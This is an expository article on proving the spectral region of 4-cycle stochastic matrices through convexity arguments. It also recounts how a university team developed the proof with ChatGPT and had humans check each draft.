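Verbeken and Ginis point out that the solutions of Ψ = 0, unlike P, need not form a convex set. For example, the chains with holding probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 both have the eigenvalue (1 + i√7)/4, so their lists of angles both solve Ψ = 0. The midpoint of the two lists has all four angles equal to 90 degrees and is not a solution, because Ψ is about −0.50 there.

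### Why the real part cannot be negative

The first limit on λ needs only the set P. Four angles that add up to 2π have an average of π/2. If every angle is at least m and below M, then so is the average:

m ≤ π/2 < M.

The left half means that λ is on or to the right of the vertical line through 0, so a ≥ 0. The right half means that λ is to the left of the vertical line through 1, so a < 1. Conversely, if 0 ≤ a < 1, the list of four right angles belongs to P, so P is not empty.

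The upper limit holds because every eigenvalue of a stochastic matrix has modulus at most 1. The lower limit depends on the one-way loop, since K4 extends far to the left of the imaginary axis.

If a = 0, then m = π/2, so all four angles must equal π/2 and all four holding probabilities must be 0. The only such chain is the one that never waits, and its nonreal eigenvalues are i and −i. If every holding probability is positive, every angle is strictly larger than m, so m < π/2 and a > 0. This is the strict inequality in Ran and Teng's wording.

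### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

The second limit depends on the shape of F. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards like a cup, so that its slope never decreases from left to right. If the slope always increases, the function is strictly convex. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, so a positive second derivative is enough for strict convexity. From the sine formula,

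F′(u) = cot(M − u) and F″(u) = 1/sin²(M − u),

and the second of these is positive for every u between 0 and M.

Vagenende and colleagues differentiate F in its longer form and get |λ − 1|² divided by (1 − α)² sin² u. The sine rule shows that the two expressions are equal. They state that F is convex for all angles between 0 and π. F is undefined from M onwards, where 1 − α would be zero or negative, but the proof uses only angles below M.

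Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average of those points. In the present case the proof takes a few lines. Draw the tangent to the graph of F at π/2. Because the slope of F increases, the graph lies above this line everywhere except at the point of contact. For each of the four angles this gives

F(uₖ) ≥ F(π/2) + F′(π/2)·(uₖ − π/2).

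Now add the four inequalities. The angles total 2π, so the four differences uₖ − π/2 add up to 0 and the terms with the slope disappear. What remains is

Ψ ≥ 4F(π/2),

with equality only when all four angles are π/2. Spreading the angles apart while keeping their total always costs something compared with keeping them equal.

The value F(π/2) is easy to find. λ appears at a right angle from the point directly below it, which is α = a. Its distance from there is b, and the distance from there to 1 is 1 − a. Hence

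Ψ ≥ 4 log( b/(1 − a) ).

If λ is an eigenvalue, Ψ is 0 somewhere on P, so the lower bound cannot be positive. This forces b ≤ 1 − a, or

a + b ≤ 1.

For example, the lower bound for 0.5 + 0.6i is 4 log 1.2, about 0.73. The four values of F add up to at least that for any holding probabilities, so 0.5 + 0.6i is never an eigenvalue. In the view from 1, the limit means that M is at least 135 degrees.

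When a + b = 1 (the equality case), Ψ has a minimum of 0, which it reaches only when all four angles are right angles. All four holding probabilities then equal a, so only uniform 4-cycle matrices can have a nonreal eigenvalue on the edge.

### What comes from 1946, and what the loop makes easier

This argument proves the bound for the loop without using Karpelevich's theorem, though the bound itself is not new. Verbeken and colleagues report that they took the right boundary from that theorem when they stated what was to be proved, but even the first draft of the proof derives the boundary from Jensen's inequality.

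The method comes from Dmitriev and Dynkin, who published it in Russian. An English translation is in an appendix to J. Swift's 1972 master's thesis at McGill University. Verbeken and colleagues call it the "trigonometric method". It starts with an equation between products, replaces the unknowns with the arguments of the factors, and then uses convexity to find the extreme values of a trigonometric expression. The 2026 proof adopts all of these steps, including the substitution uₖ = Arg(λ − αₖ).

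The one-way loop simplifies the first step. In a general 4×4 stochastic matrix, all sixteen entries may be nonzero and the determinant does not reduce to two products, so a product equation has to come from geometry. In their proof of the Karpelevich theorem, Verbeken and Ginis start with a polygon that fits into itself after multiplication by λ. They replace and move its corners until the places where the image touches the sides follow a regular order, before they can multiply the resulting relations into one equation. After that, the sum of the angles is fixed and Jensen's inequality bounds the modulus, as here.

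On the edge of K4 between 1 and i, their general equation becomes the product equation of the 4-cycle matrices, with four angles that add up to 2π. The product equation follows directly from the zeros in a 4-cycle matrix, so it holds for every eigenvalue of the matrix, not just those on the edge.

### The lower bound for two points

For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the smallest value of Ψ is

4 log(0.4/0.7) ≈ −2.24.

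It occurs when all four holding probabilities are 0.3. The left side of the product equation is (0.4i)⁴ = 0.0256 and the right side is 0.7⁴ = 0.2401, so the left side is too small by a factor of about 9.4. The chain with holding probabilities 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 came closer to 0, with Ψ = −0.94.

For 0.1 + 0.5i, which the conjecture excludes, the smallest value is 4 log(0.5/0.9) ≈ −2.35. This point also satisfies 0 ≤ a < 1 and a + b ≤ 1, so neither limit rules it out. Since Ψ starts below 0 for both points, whether they are eigenvalues depends on how large Ψ can get.

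## Why can no eigenvalue lie to the left of the curve?

Jensen's inequality gives the smallest value of Ψ, but the left boundary depends on the largest. If Ψ is below 0 on the whole feasible set P, it never equals 0, so λ is not an eigenvalue of any 4-cycle matrix. The proof therefore requires the largest possible sum of four values of F when the four angles have a fixed total. Ψ is smallest when the angles are equal, which suggests that it is largest when they are as unequal as P allows, and Karamata's inequality makes this precise.

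### Majorization and Karamata's inequality

Take two lists of numbers with the same length and the same total, and sort each from largest to smallest. The first list majorizes the second if its largest number is at least as large as the other's, its two largest numbers add up to at least as much as the other's two largest, and so on down the list. For example, 7, 1, 1, 1 majorizes 4, 3, 2, 1:

| Sum of | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
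|---|---|---|
| the largest number | 7 | 4 |
| the two largest | 8 | 7 |
| the three largest | 9 | 9 |
| all four | 10 | 10 |

By Karamata's inequality, if one list majorizes another and f is convex, then the sum of f over the first list is at least the sum over the second. If f is strictly convex, the sums are equal only when the two lists contain the same numbers. For f(x) = x², the sums for the lists in the table are 52 and 30. Jensen's inequality is a special case, because every list majorizes the list that repeats its average. For both lists in the table, that list is 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, and its squares add up to 25.

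For some pairs of lists, neither majorizes the other. The list 6, 2, 2, 0 has a larger first number than 5, 5, 0, 0, but its two largest numbers add up to 8 rather than 10. Different convex functions rank these lists differently. The sum of x² is larger for the second list (50 against 44), but the sum of max(x − 5, 0) is larger for the first (1 against 0). Finding the maximum of Ψ with Karamata's inequality therefore requires a single list in P that majorizes all the others.

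### The two cases

The natural candidate gives three angles their lowest value m and leaves the rest of the total to the fourth. The fourth angle is then

U = 2π − 3m.

Every angle in P must be below M, so this list belongs to P only if U < M, that is, 3m + M > 2π.

Suppose first that 3m + M ≤ 2π. Vagenende and colleagues let one angle approach M from below and divide the remainder equally among the other three. Those three angles tend to (2π − M)/3, which is at least m by assumption and below M because M is greater than π/2. The lists therefore belong to P once the fourth angle is close enough to M. Three of the values of F stay bounded while the fourth grows without limit, so Ψ has no upper bound. In the chain, this corresponds to one state whose holding probability approaches 1.

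The point 0.3 + 0.4i falls under this case, since 3m + M is about 309.6 degrees. If one state has holding probability 0.99 and the other three about 0.155, the angles add up to 360 degrees and Ψ is about 2.32. If all four holding probabilities are 0.3, Ψ is about −2.24. Ψ takes every value in between, including 0, so 0.3 + 0.4i is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix.

Now suppose that 3m + M > 2π, so U < M. Since m is at most π/2, U is at least π/2 and therefore at least m, which puts the list (U, m, m, m) in P. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄ be any other list in P, in sorted order. Every angle is at least m, which limits the partial sums:

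```
v₁            =  2π − (v₂ + v₃ + v₄)  ≤  2π − 3m  =  U
v₁ + v₂       =  2π − (v₃ + v₄)       ≤  2π − 2m  =  U + m
v₁ + v₂ + v₃  =  2π − v₄              ≤  2π − m   =  U + 2m
```

The right-hand sides are the partial sums of (U, m, m, m), so this list majorizes every list in P. Because F is strictly convex, Karamata's inequality gives

Ψ ≤ 3F(m) + F(U),

with equality only when three of the angles are m and the fourth is U. An angle of m corresponds to a holding probability of 0. The maximum therefore comes from a chain in which at most one state can wait, which is why the one-loop matrices trace the left boundary.

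Verbeken and Ginis get the same bound without Karamata's inequality. For four states, the lists in P fill a solid tetrahedron whose corners are the four arrangements of (U, m, m, m). Every list is a weighted average of the corners, and because Ψ is convex, its value at that list is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. Ψ has the same value at all four corners, so that value is the maximum. When 3m + M ≤ 2π, the requirement that every angle stay below M excludes the corners, and Ψ grows without limit as an angle approaches M.

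The upper bound on Ψ can also be seen on the graph of F. Since F is convex, the chord joining the points of the graph at m and U lies on or above the graph, so each F(uₖ) is at most the height of the chord at uₖ. The four angles exceed m by a total of U − m, so these four heights add up to 3F(m) + F(U).

### Points with G ≤ 0 always have a finite maximum

Ψ is bounded above only when 3m + M > 2π. If some point to the left of the curve had 3m + M ≤ 2π, Ψ would take both negative and arbitrarily large values there, so the point would be an eigenvalue and the conjecture would be false. By Lemma 6.6 of Vagenende and colleagues, no such point exists, because 3m + M > 2π whenever b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≤ 0.

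The lemma took a disproportionate share of the work on the proof, according to Verbeken and colleagues. Its steps are school algebra, but several square an inequality or multiply it by a denominator. Squaring keeps the direction of an inequality when both sides are nonnegative, and multiplying keeps it when the multiplier is positive, so each of these steps requires checking the signs first.

Start by writing s for b². Then G becomes a quadratic in s:

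G = s² + (2a² + 2a − 1)s + (a² + a)² + 2a².

The coefficient of s² is positive, so G can be 0 or negative only if the quadratic has a real root. Its discriminant is −(2a + 1)(6a − 1), so, as before, a must be at most 1/6. Vagenende and colleagues write a < 1/6 at this step, which leaves out the rightmost point of the curve, (1 + i√11)/6, where G is 0. The omission is harmless because the remaining steps also work for a = 1/6.

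On the imaginary axis, a = 0, so m = π/2 and M = π − arctan b. The sum 3m + M is then 5π/2 − arctan b, which exceeds 2π because an arctangent is always less than π/2.

For 0 < a ≤ 1/6, the next step is to show that b² > 3a². As G ≤ 0, b² lies between the two roots of the quadratic, so it is at least the smaller one:

s₋ = ( 1 − 2a − 2a² − √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)) ) / 2.

The inequality s₋ > 3a² rearranges to

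(1 − 4a)(1 + 2a) > √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

The left side is positive because a is below 1/4, so we can compare the two sides by squaring them. Since (1 − 4a)²(1 + 2a) = 1 − 6a + 32a³, the square of the left side exceeds the square of the right by 32a³(1 + 2a), which is positive. Therefore b² > 3a². Since tan m = b/a, m is greater than π/3, or 60 degrees.

This lower limit on m makes it possible to turn the claim about angles into one about tangents. Because 1 − a is positive, M = π − arctan(b/(1 − a)), and the claim 3m + M > 2π is the same as

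3m − π > arctan( b/(1 − a) ).

As m lies between π/3 and π/2, the left side lies between 0 and π/2, and so does the right. The tangent increases over that range, so taking tangents preserves the inequality. The tangent of 3m − π equals that of 3m, and the triple-angle formula gives

b(b² − 3a²) / ( a(3b² − a²) ) > b/(1 − a).

The quantities a, b, 1 − a and 3b² − a² are all positive, so b can be cancelled and the denominators cleared. Moving everything to one side leaves the condition N > 0, where

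N(a,b) = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b² = (1 − 4a)b² − a²(3 − 4a).

For fixed a, N increases with b² because 1 − 4a is positive. It is zero at

s₀ = a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a).

Since b² is at least s₋, it is enough to show that s₋ > s₀. Multiplying by the positive number 2(1 − 4a) and rearranging gives

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

The left side is positive because 1 − 6a ≥ 0 and 16a³ > 0, and the right side is nonnegative, so we can square both sides again. By the identity used earlier, the square of the right side is (1 − 6a)² + 32a³(1 − 6a). The square of the left side exceeds this by 256a⁶, which is positive. The inequality therefore holds, so N is positive and the lemma follows.

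The remainder 256a⁶ is tiny when a is small, so the curve lies close to the points where Ψ is unbounded above. On the line a = 0.1, Ψ is unbounded above for b up to about 0.2082, and the lower crossing of the curve G = 0 is at b ≈ 0.2088. A rough estimate could easily have put these two values in the wrong order.

### How large the maximum is

We still need to find when the maximum, 3F(m) + F(U), is at least 0. A state with angle m has holding probability 0, so F(m) = log|λ|. The fourth state has angle U and holding probability α = a − b·cot U, so F(U) = log(|λ − α|/(1 − α)).

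The number λ³ has angle 3m and modulus |λ|³. Since U = 2π − 3m, the sine and cosine of U follow from the imaginary and real parts of λ³:

```
sin U  =  −sin 3m  =  b(b² − 3a²) / |λ|³
cos U  =   cos 3m  =  a(a² − 3b²) / |λ|³
```

These give the two lengths in F(U):

```
|λ − α|  =  b / sin U          =  |λ|³ / (b² − 3a²)
1 − α    =  1 − a + b·cot U    =  N / (b² − 3a²)
```

The division by b² − 3a² is allowed because M is less than π, so 3m + M > 2π forces m above π/3. N is positive because 1 − α is. Hence F(U) = log(|λ|³/N), and adding 3F(m) = log|λ|³ gives

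**the maximum of Ψ = log( |λ|⁶ / N ).**

The maximum is at least 0 exactly when |λ|⁶ ≥ N. This condition looks different from G ≥ 0, but the two are equivalent because of the identity

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²·G.

Vagenende and colleagues state it without printing the expansion. It is short if one writes r for |λ|² = a² + b² and replaces b² by r − a² everywhere. Then

```
|λ − 1|²  =  r − 2a + 1
G         =  r² + 2ar + 4a² − r
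N         =  8a³ − 4a² − 4ar + r
```

Multiplying G by each of the three terms of |λ − 1|² gives

```
  r·G   =   r³ + 2ar² + 4a²r − r²
−2a·G   =      − 2ar² − 4a²r       − 8a³ + 2ar
  1·G   =                     r²   + 2ar + 4a² − r
```

The terms in ar², a²r and r² cancel, leaving r³ − 8a³ + 4a² + 4ar − r, which equals |λ|⁶ − N.

The factor |λ − 1|² also has a simple explanation. For a one-loop matrix, the equation λ³(λ − α) = 1 − α can be solved for the holding probability:

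α = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1).

This is real exactly when the product of λ⁴ − 1 and the conjugate of λ³ − 1 is real. Expanding that product gives the imaginary part b(|λ|⁶ − N). Both λ⁴ − 1 and λ³ − 1 have the factor λ − 1, so the product contains λ − 1 times its conjugate, which is |λ − 1|². The product of the remaining factors has imaginary part b·G. Verbeken and Ginis use this argument for cycles of every length, with n and n − 1 as the exponents.

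The identity also gives a shorter proof of Lemma 6.6 than the one Vagenende and colleagues give. It is pure algebra and holds for all a and b, so using it there is not circular. If G ≤ 0, then N ≥ |λ|⁶, so N is positive. For 0 < a ≤ 1/6, positive N means that b² > a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a) > 3a². This proves the two facts needed for the tangent step without square roots or a comparison of roots.

### The inequality and its strict form

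Let λ be a nonreal eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix, with b > 0. By the criterion, Ψ is 0 somewhere on P. If 3m + M ≤ 2π, Lemma 6.6 gives G > 0, because G ≤ 0 would force the opposite inequality. If 3m + M > 2π, the maximum of Ψ is at least 0, so |λ|⁶ ≥ N and |λ − 1|²·G ≥ 0. As λ is not real, |λ − 1|² is positive. So in both cases

G(a,b) ≥ 0.

Ran and Teng conjectured the strict inequality for chains in which every holding probability is positive. In such a chain, all four angles are greater than m, so they are not an arrangement of (U, m, m, m). If 3m + M > 2π, the equality condition in Karamata's inequality then implies that the value of Ψ at the chain's angles is strictly less than the maximum of Ψ. That value is 0, so the maximum is positive and G > 0. If 3m + M ≤ 2π, G > 0 by Lemma 6.6.

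This proves Conjecture 20 as Ran and Teng stated it, since a > 0 for such chains by the earlier result and every eigenvalue of a 4×4 stochastic matrix lies in K4.

The argument proves slightly more than the conjecture. It shows that G > 0 whenever at least two holding probabilities are positive, so a nonreal eigenvalue can lie on the curve only if at most one is positive. It also shows that the e₃ term in the formula G = e₂(a² + b² + 2a) − e₃(1 + 2a) never outweighs the e₂ term, whatever the four holding probabilities are.

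### The point 0.1 + 0.5i

For λ = 0.1 + 0.5i, m is about 78.69 degrees and M about 150.95 degrees. The sum 3m + M is about 387 degrees, so Ψ has a finite maximum. Here |λ|² = 0.26, which gives |λ|⁶ = 0.017576, and

N = 0.004 − 0.03 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.124.

Ψ ranges from about −2.35 to log(0.017576/0.124) ≈ −1.95, so it stays well below 0, and 0.1 + 0.5i is not an eigenvalue of any 4-cycle matrix. The identity agrees with the value of G found earlier, since |λ − 1|² = 1.06 and 1.06 × (−0.1004) = −0.106424 = 0.017576 − 0.124.

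The chain that comes closest has one state with a holding probability of about 0.436 and three with a holding probability of zero. If we start with a score at state 1 and follow the eigenvector equations around the loop, the score returns at the right angle but at only 14% of its original size. Moving the nonzero holding probability to a different state gives the same fraction, and every other choice of holding probabilities that produces the right angle gives a smaller one.

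The range of Ψ along the line a = 0.1 shows where eigenvalues are possible:

| b | G(0.1, b) | Smallest Ψ | Largest Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.015 | −7.17 | no limit |
| 0.21 | −0.0004 | −5.82 | −1.07 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | −4.39 | −3.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −2.35 | −1.95 |
| 0.7 | −0.11 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| 0.88 | 0.028 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

The range includes 0 only in the first and last rows, where G is positive. At b = 0.88, the point lies in the thin strip between the curve and the line a + b = 1. Ψ can vary by only about 0.19 there, but it can still reach 0.

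## Is every remaining point the eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix?

Every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of a 4-cycle matrix satisfies 0 ≤ a < 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≥ 0. The converse is that every nonreal number meeting these three conditions is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. Conjecture 20, as the VUB team restates it, does not include this converse.

The range of Ψ shows that every point strictly inside the region is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. Let λ = a + ib with b > 0, a ≥ 0, a + b < 1 and G > 0. When all four angles are right angles, Ψ equals 4 log(b/(1 − a)), which is negative because b < 1 − a. If 3m + M ≤ 2π, Ψ has no upper bound. Otherwise its maximum is log(|λ|⁶/N), which is positive because G > 0. In both cases Ψ takes negative and positive values on a connected set, so it equals 0 somewhere, and λ is an eigenvalue.

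The drafts that Verbeken and colleagues reproduce all prove the converse this way. Vagenende and colleagues replaced this argument with one that also constructs a matrix, although the outline near the start of their paper still describes the old argument. The new argument starts from matrices for the two edges.

### Matrices for the two edges

On the right edge, a + b = 1, the uniform matrices are enough. With holding probability 1 − x at every state, they have the nonreal eigenvalues 1 − x ± ix. As x varies over 0 < x ≤ 1, the eigenvalue 1 − x + ix reaches every nonreal point of the edge.

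The left edge takes more care. As the holding probability α of a one-loop matrix rises from 0 towards 1, its eigenvalue moves along the curve from i towards 0, but Vagenende and colleagues do not spell out why it covers the whole curve. An argument in the earlier drafts shows that it does. For any point λ with b > 0, a ≥ 0 and G = 0, Lemma 6.6 gives 3m + M > 2π, so Ψ has a finite maximum. The identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²·G shows that this maximum is 0, and Ψ reaches it at the angles (U, m, m, m). By the existence criterion, some matrix with these angles has eigenvalue λ. Three of the angles are m, so three of the holding probabilities are 0 and the matrix is a one-loop matrix.

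The same calculation gives its holding probability. Since 1 − α = N/(b² − 3a²), and N = |λ|⁶ on the curve,

1 − α = |λ|⁶/(b² − 3a²).

At the rightmost point of the curve, (1 + i√11)/6, |λ|² is 1/3 and b² − 3a² is 2/9. So 1 − α = (1/27)/(2/9) = 1/6, and α = 5/6, which agrees with the holding probability found earlier.

### Sliding an eigenvalue towards 1

Suppose a 4-cycle matrix A has the eigenvalue μ, with eigenvector v. For a number s between 0 and 1, consider the mixture

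(1 − s)I + sA.

Applied to v, the identity matrix returns v and A returns μv, so the mixture has the eigenvalue

λ = (1 − s) + sμ = 1 + s(μ − 1).

This point lies on the segment from 1 to μ, at a fraction s of the distance from 1. The identity matrix is diagonal, so mixing it in adds no new moves between states, and the mixture is again a 4-cycle matrix, with holding probabilities 1 − s(1 − αₖ).

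Mixing changes the Markov chain so that at each step, whatever state it is in, it pauses with probability 1 − s and takes a step of A with probability s. This multiplies the average stay in every state by 1/s and leaves the long-run share of time in each state unchanged.

Therefore, if a nonreal number μ is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix, so is every point between μ and 1. A set with this property is called star-convex with respect to 1. Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry (2025) had already studied this property for stochastic matrices in general in *Star-Convexity of the Eigenvalue Regions for Stochastic Matrices and Certain Subclasses*. The right edge is a simple case, since the uniform matrices are mixtures of I and C, where C is the matrix of the chain that moves at every step and has the eigenvalue i.

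The region K4 of eigenvalues of all 4×4 stochastic matrices is star-convex with respect to both 0 and 1, and Johnson and colleagues note that the same holds for every size. The 4-cycle region is not star-convex with respect to 0, since it contains i but not i/2, where G(0, 1/2) = 1/16 − 1/4 is negative. Shrinking an eigenvalue towards 0 relied on random jumps to other states, and a 4-cycle matrix gives most of those jumps probability zero.

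### Why the ray from 1 must meet the curve

To reach an interior point λ by mixing, we need a point μ on the left curve such that λ lies on the line segment from 1 to μ. Vagenende and colleagues assert that such a point exists, and the proof is short.

Follow the ray from λ away from 1. It reaches the imaginary axis at height b/(1 − a), which lies strictly between 0 and 1 because a + b < 1. On that axis,

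G(0,b) = b⁴ − b² = b²(b² − 1),

and this is negative for every b between 0 and 1. So G is positive at λ and negative where the ray meets the axis. It must be 0 somewhere in between, at a point μ with positive real part. A one-loop matrix has the eigenvalue μ, and mixing it with the identity gives λ. This completes the second proof of the converse.

The ray cannot meet the curve twice before it reaches the axis. If it did, mixing would turn the one-loop matrix for the farther point into a matrix for the nearer one, with all four holding probabilities positive. Every nonreal eigenvalue of such a matrix has G > 0, so the nearer point could not be on the curve. Any numerical method that finds a sign change of G along the ray therefore finds the right point.

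### A recipe, worked for 0.3 + 0.4i

Here are the steps for a point λ = a + ib inside the region, with b > 0:

1. Write the points of the ray as 1 + t(λ − 1), and find the t between 1 and 1/(1 − a) at which G = 0. Call the point μ.
2. Compute the holding probability α of the one-loop matrix for μ from 1 − α = |μ|⁶/(Im(μ)² − 3Re(μ)²).
3. Set s = 1/t. The holding probabilities are 1 − s(1 − α) for one state and 1 − s for each of the other three.

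For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the points of the ray are (1 − 0.7t) + 0.4t·i. Substituting these into G gives

0.4225t⁴ − 2.73t³ + 7.83t² − 11.2t + 6 = 0.

At t = 1 the left side is 0.3225, the value of G at λ, and at t = 1/0.7 it is about −0.22. The solution between them is t ≈ 1.1952, so

μ ≈ 0.1633 + 0.4781i.

Here |μ|⁶ ≈ 0.01663 and the denominator in step 2 is about 0.1485. Hence 1 − α ≈ 0.1120 and α ≈ 0.888. Since s ≈ 0.8367, the holding probabilities after mixing are about

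0.9063, 0.1633, 0.1633, 0.1633.

The real part of μ is also 0.1633, but this is a coincidence. The chain stays in the first state for about 10.7 steps on average and in each of the others for about 1.2.

The product equation provides a check:

```
(λ − 0.1633)³                 ≈  −0.0630 − 0.0416i
 λ − 0.9063                   ≈  −0.6063 + 0.4i
product of the two            ≈   0.0549
(1 − 0.1633)³ · (1 − 0.9063)  ≈   0.0549
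```

The imaginary part of the product cancels, and the two sides agree. The matrix's four eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is about 1.396. Two of them are 0.3 ± 0.4i and one is 1, so the fourth is about −0.204.

The same steps work in the two narrow parts of the region on the line a = 0.1:

| Eigenvalue wanted | Point μ on the curve | s | Holding probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
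| 0.3 + 0.4i | 0.163 + 0.478i | 0.837 | 0.906 and three of 0.163 |
| 0.1 + 0.15i | 0.078 + 0.154i | 0.976 | 0.995 and three of 0.024 |
| 0.1 + 0.88i | 0.074 + 0.905i | 0.972 | 0.320 and three of 0.028 |

For the excluded point 0.1 + 0.5i, the curve crosses the ray between 1 and the point. Reaching the point from that crossing would require s ≈ 1.07, and three of the holding probabilities would have to be about −0.07.

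Verbeken and Ginis give the construction for cycles of every length. In their version too, all states but one can share the same holding probability. So although a 4-cycle matrix has four free numbers, two values are enough to produce any nonreal eigenvalue in the region.

The matrix from the recipe is usually not the only one. Another matrix with eigenvalue 0.3 + 0.4i has two holding probabilities equal to zero. Then e₃ = 0, and the formula G = e₂(a² + b² + 2a) − e₃(1 + 2a) gives e₂ = 0.3225/0.85 ≈ 0.379, which is the product of the other two holding probabilities. The characteristic equation fixes their sum at 111/85 ≈ 1.306, so they are about 0.870 and 0.436. This matrix has the same nonreal pair of eigenvalues as the one from the recipe. Setting two holding probabilities to zero does not work everywhere, since points on the right edge come only from uniform matrices.

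### Real eigenvalues

The angles give no information about the real eigenvalues, which fill the interval [−1, 1]. None lie outside it, because every eigenvalue of a stochastic matrix has modulus at most 1. The uniform matrix with holding probability 1 − x has the eigenvalue 1 − 2x, which takes every value in [−1, 1) as x ranges over (0, 1]. Every 4-cycle matrix also has the eigenvalue 1.

Nonreal eigenvalues surround each point strictly between 0 and 1, since G is positive there and stays positive for small b. No nonreal eigenvalue has a negative real part, so none lies near the points between −1 and 0, and this part of the region is only a line segment.

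The spike depends on the number of states being even. For a real eigenvalue r ≤ 0, every factor r − αₖ in the product equation is negative or zero, while the right side is positive. The equation can hold with four factors, because four negative numbers have a positive product, but not with three. Verbeken and Ginis show that the real eigenvalues fill [−1, 1] for every even cycle length from four up, but only (0, 1] for every odd length from three up.

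### If a state may hold the chain forever

The proof requires every holding probability to be below 1, because F contains the logarithm of 1 − α. The target theorem that the VUB team first gave to ChatGPT also allowed holding probabilities equal to 1, but the drafts exclude that value.

For four states, allowing αₖ to be 1 makes no difference to the region. If some αₖ is 1, the eigenvalues are the four holding probabilities. These lie between 0 and 1, and every number in that range is already an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix with all holding probabilities below 1. With an odd number of states, Verbeken and Ginis find that allowing 1 adds a single point, 0. For example, the 3-cycle matrix with holding probabilities 1, 0 and 0 has the eigenvalue 0, but no 3-cycle matrix has it when all the holding probabilities are below 1.

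### The complete region

Combining the real and nonreal cases, Vagenende and colleagues obtain the spectral region of the 4-cycle matrices:

**{ a + ib : 0 ≤ a < 1, a + |b| ≤ 1, G(a,b) ≥ 0 } ∪ [−1, 1], where G(a,b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².**

When a is at least 1/6, the condition on G holds automatically, so a one-way loop can produce every eigenvalue with real part at least 1/6 that any four-state Markov chain can have. Restricting the chain to waiting or advancing rules out eigenvalues only when their real part is below 1/6.

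## How was the proof found, and who did what?

Verbeken and colleagues described the chats that led to the proof in a case study in February 2026, and the proof itself appeared in a separate paper in May. The case study links to seven chat transcripts and reproduces four successive drafts of the proof, labelled A to D, so readers can check its account against them. The account mostly matches these documents, but it differs from the drafts in several places.

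The VUB team calls its method vibe-proving, defined as "sustained, iterative theorem development through conversational interaction". The name comes from vibe-coding, in which a programmer describes a program in plain language and a language model writes the code. The programmer can run the program to see whether it works. A proof can't be tested this way, so someone has to check every step, because one hidden gap can invalidate the whole argument. Related names were already in use. *Vibe Reasoning*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes how humans and AI jointly solved a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Science Friday's radio programme *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) used the VUB team's term for the wider trend.

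### From casual tests to a record

The project began without a plan, as the team tried out ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking) on problems from its research area, including Conjecture 20. The team did not systematically keep the conversations until the model's approach to the conjecture began to look workable. To fill the gap, it reconstructed its first prompts and gave them to the newer ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking). These reruns are Transcripts 1 and 2, and the original conversations begin with Transcript 3.

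| Transcript | What happened in it |
|---|---|
| 1 (rerun) | The team gave the target theorem and asked for a strategy. ChatGPT replied with a plan and later checked some algebra with its Python tool. |
| 2 (rerun) | A "hypercritical" review found a gap in the majorization step. |
| 3 | A review of draft A, the first full attempt, produced a list of gaps. |
| 4 | This conversation corresponds to draft C, the first essentially complete proof. |
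| 5 | A review checked the lemma that is now Lemma 6.6, and the factorization that produces G. |
| 6 | A review in a fresh chat found the same faults as Transcript 3 and supported the repair of one of them. |
| 7 | ChatGPT rewrote the proof in structured steps, which became draft D. |

Four of the seven conversations are reviews of existing text.

The origin of the main idea is the least documented part of the proof's history. Transcript 1 shows that ChatGPT-5.2 could produce the plan from the prompts as the team reconstructed them, but not what the team had told ChatGPT-5.1 or how many attempts came before the plan. The team had also tried the model on other problems, but the case study does not include the results.

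### What the people supplied

The VUB team chose the problem and expanded the goal from the conjecture to the complete nonreal region. They could do this because Ran and Teng had a matrix family for the left edge, and the team saw that the uniform matrices supply the right edge. The team wrote the larger goal as a target theorem, gave it to ChatGPT with Ran and Teng's paper, and pointed the model towards the method of Dmitriev and Dynkin.

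The prompt helped a great deal, because it contained the theorem to be proved and a rough outline of the method, and the finished proof follows the steps of the 1946 method. The target theorem even included the matrices that turn out to be extreme, as the families that reach the two edges.

Wu and colleagues argue that the strongest models already have the knowledge to solve hard problems but fail to apply it at the right time or in the right way, and they use generic prompts to draw it out. The VUB prompt, by contrast, named a specific method, so the surviving transcripts are no evidence about whether ChatGPT would have used Dmitriev and Dynkin's work without being pointed to it.

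### What the model supplied

ChatGPT's reply outlined the eventual proof. It proposed the product equation for the 4-cycle matrices, the angles uₖ, the convex function F, and the use of Jensen's inequality for one bound and Karamata's for the other. Nobody had applied the 1946 method to this family before. The authors consider proposing an overall structure like this to be the model's most valuable contribution.

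The second contribution was algebra. According to the case study, ChatGPT produced the identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²·G "after some manipulation" and helped to confirm it in Transcript 5. Draft A already contains the identity but not the expansion that proves it, which draft D supplies.

The case study is not quite consistent about who formulated the target theorem. One passage of the discussion credits the model with an early architecture consisting of the "characterization theorem + trigonometric strategy", but the chronology and the list of contributions both attribute the theorem statement to humans. The statement should count as human work, because the chronology is the more specific account and reproduces the statement that went into the prompt.

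The paper lists the strategy's modest novelty among its limitations, because the proof stayed within the classical template and the model's main contribution was to assemble and adapt it.

Verbeken used AI in a similar way on "monotone" 3×3 stochastic matrices. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Spectrally Complete Subsets and Eigenvalue Regions of classes of Stochastic Matrices*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) describe how AI helped to identify the extreme matrices and the inequalities, with rigorous verification afterwards.

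### An angle in the wrong quadrant

Draft A already has the structure of the finished proof of the three necessary conditions. The case study lists three faults in it: the handling of arctangents, a false inequality in Lemma 2, and missing algebra between the maximum of Ψ and the curve G = 0.

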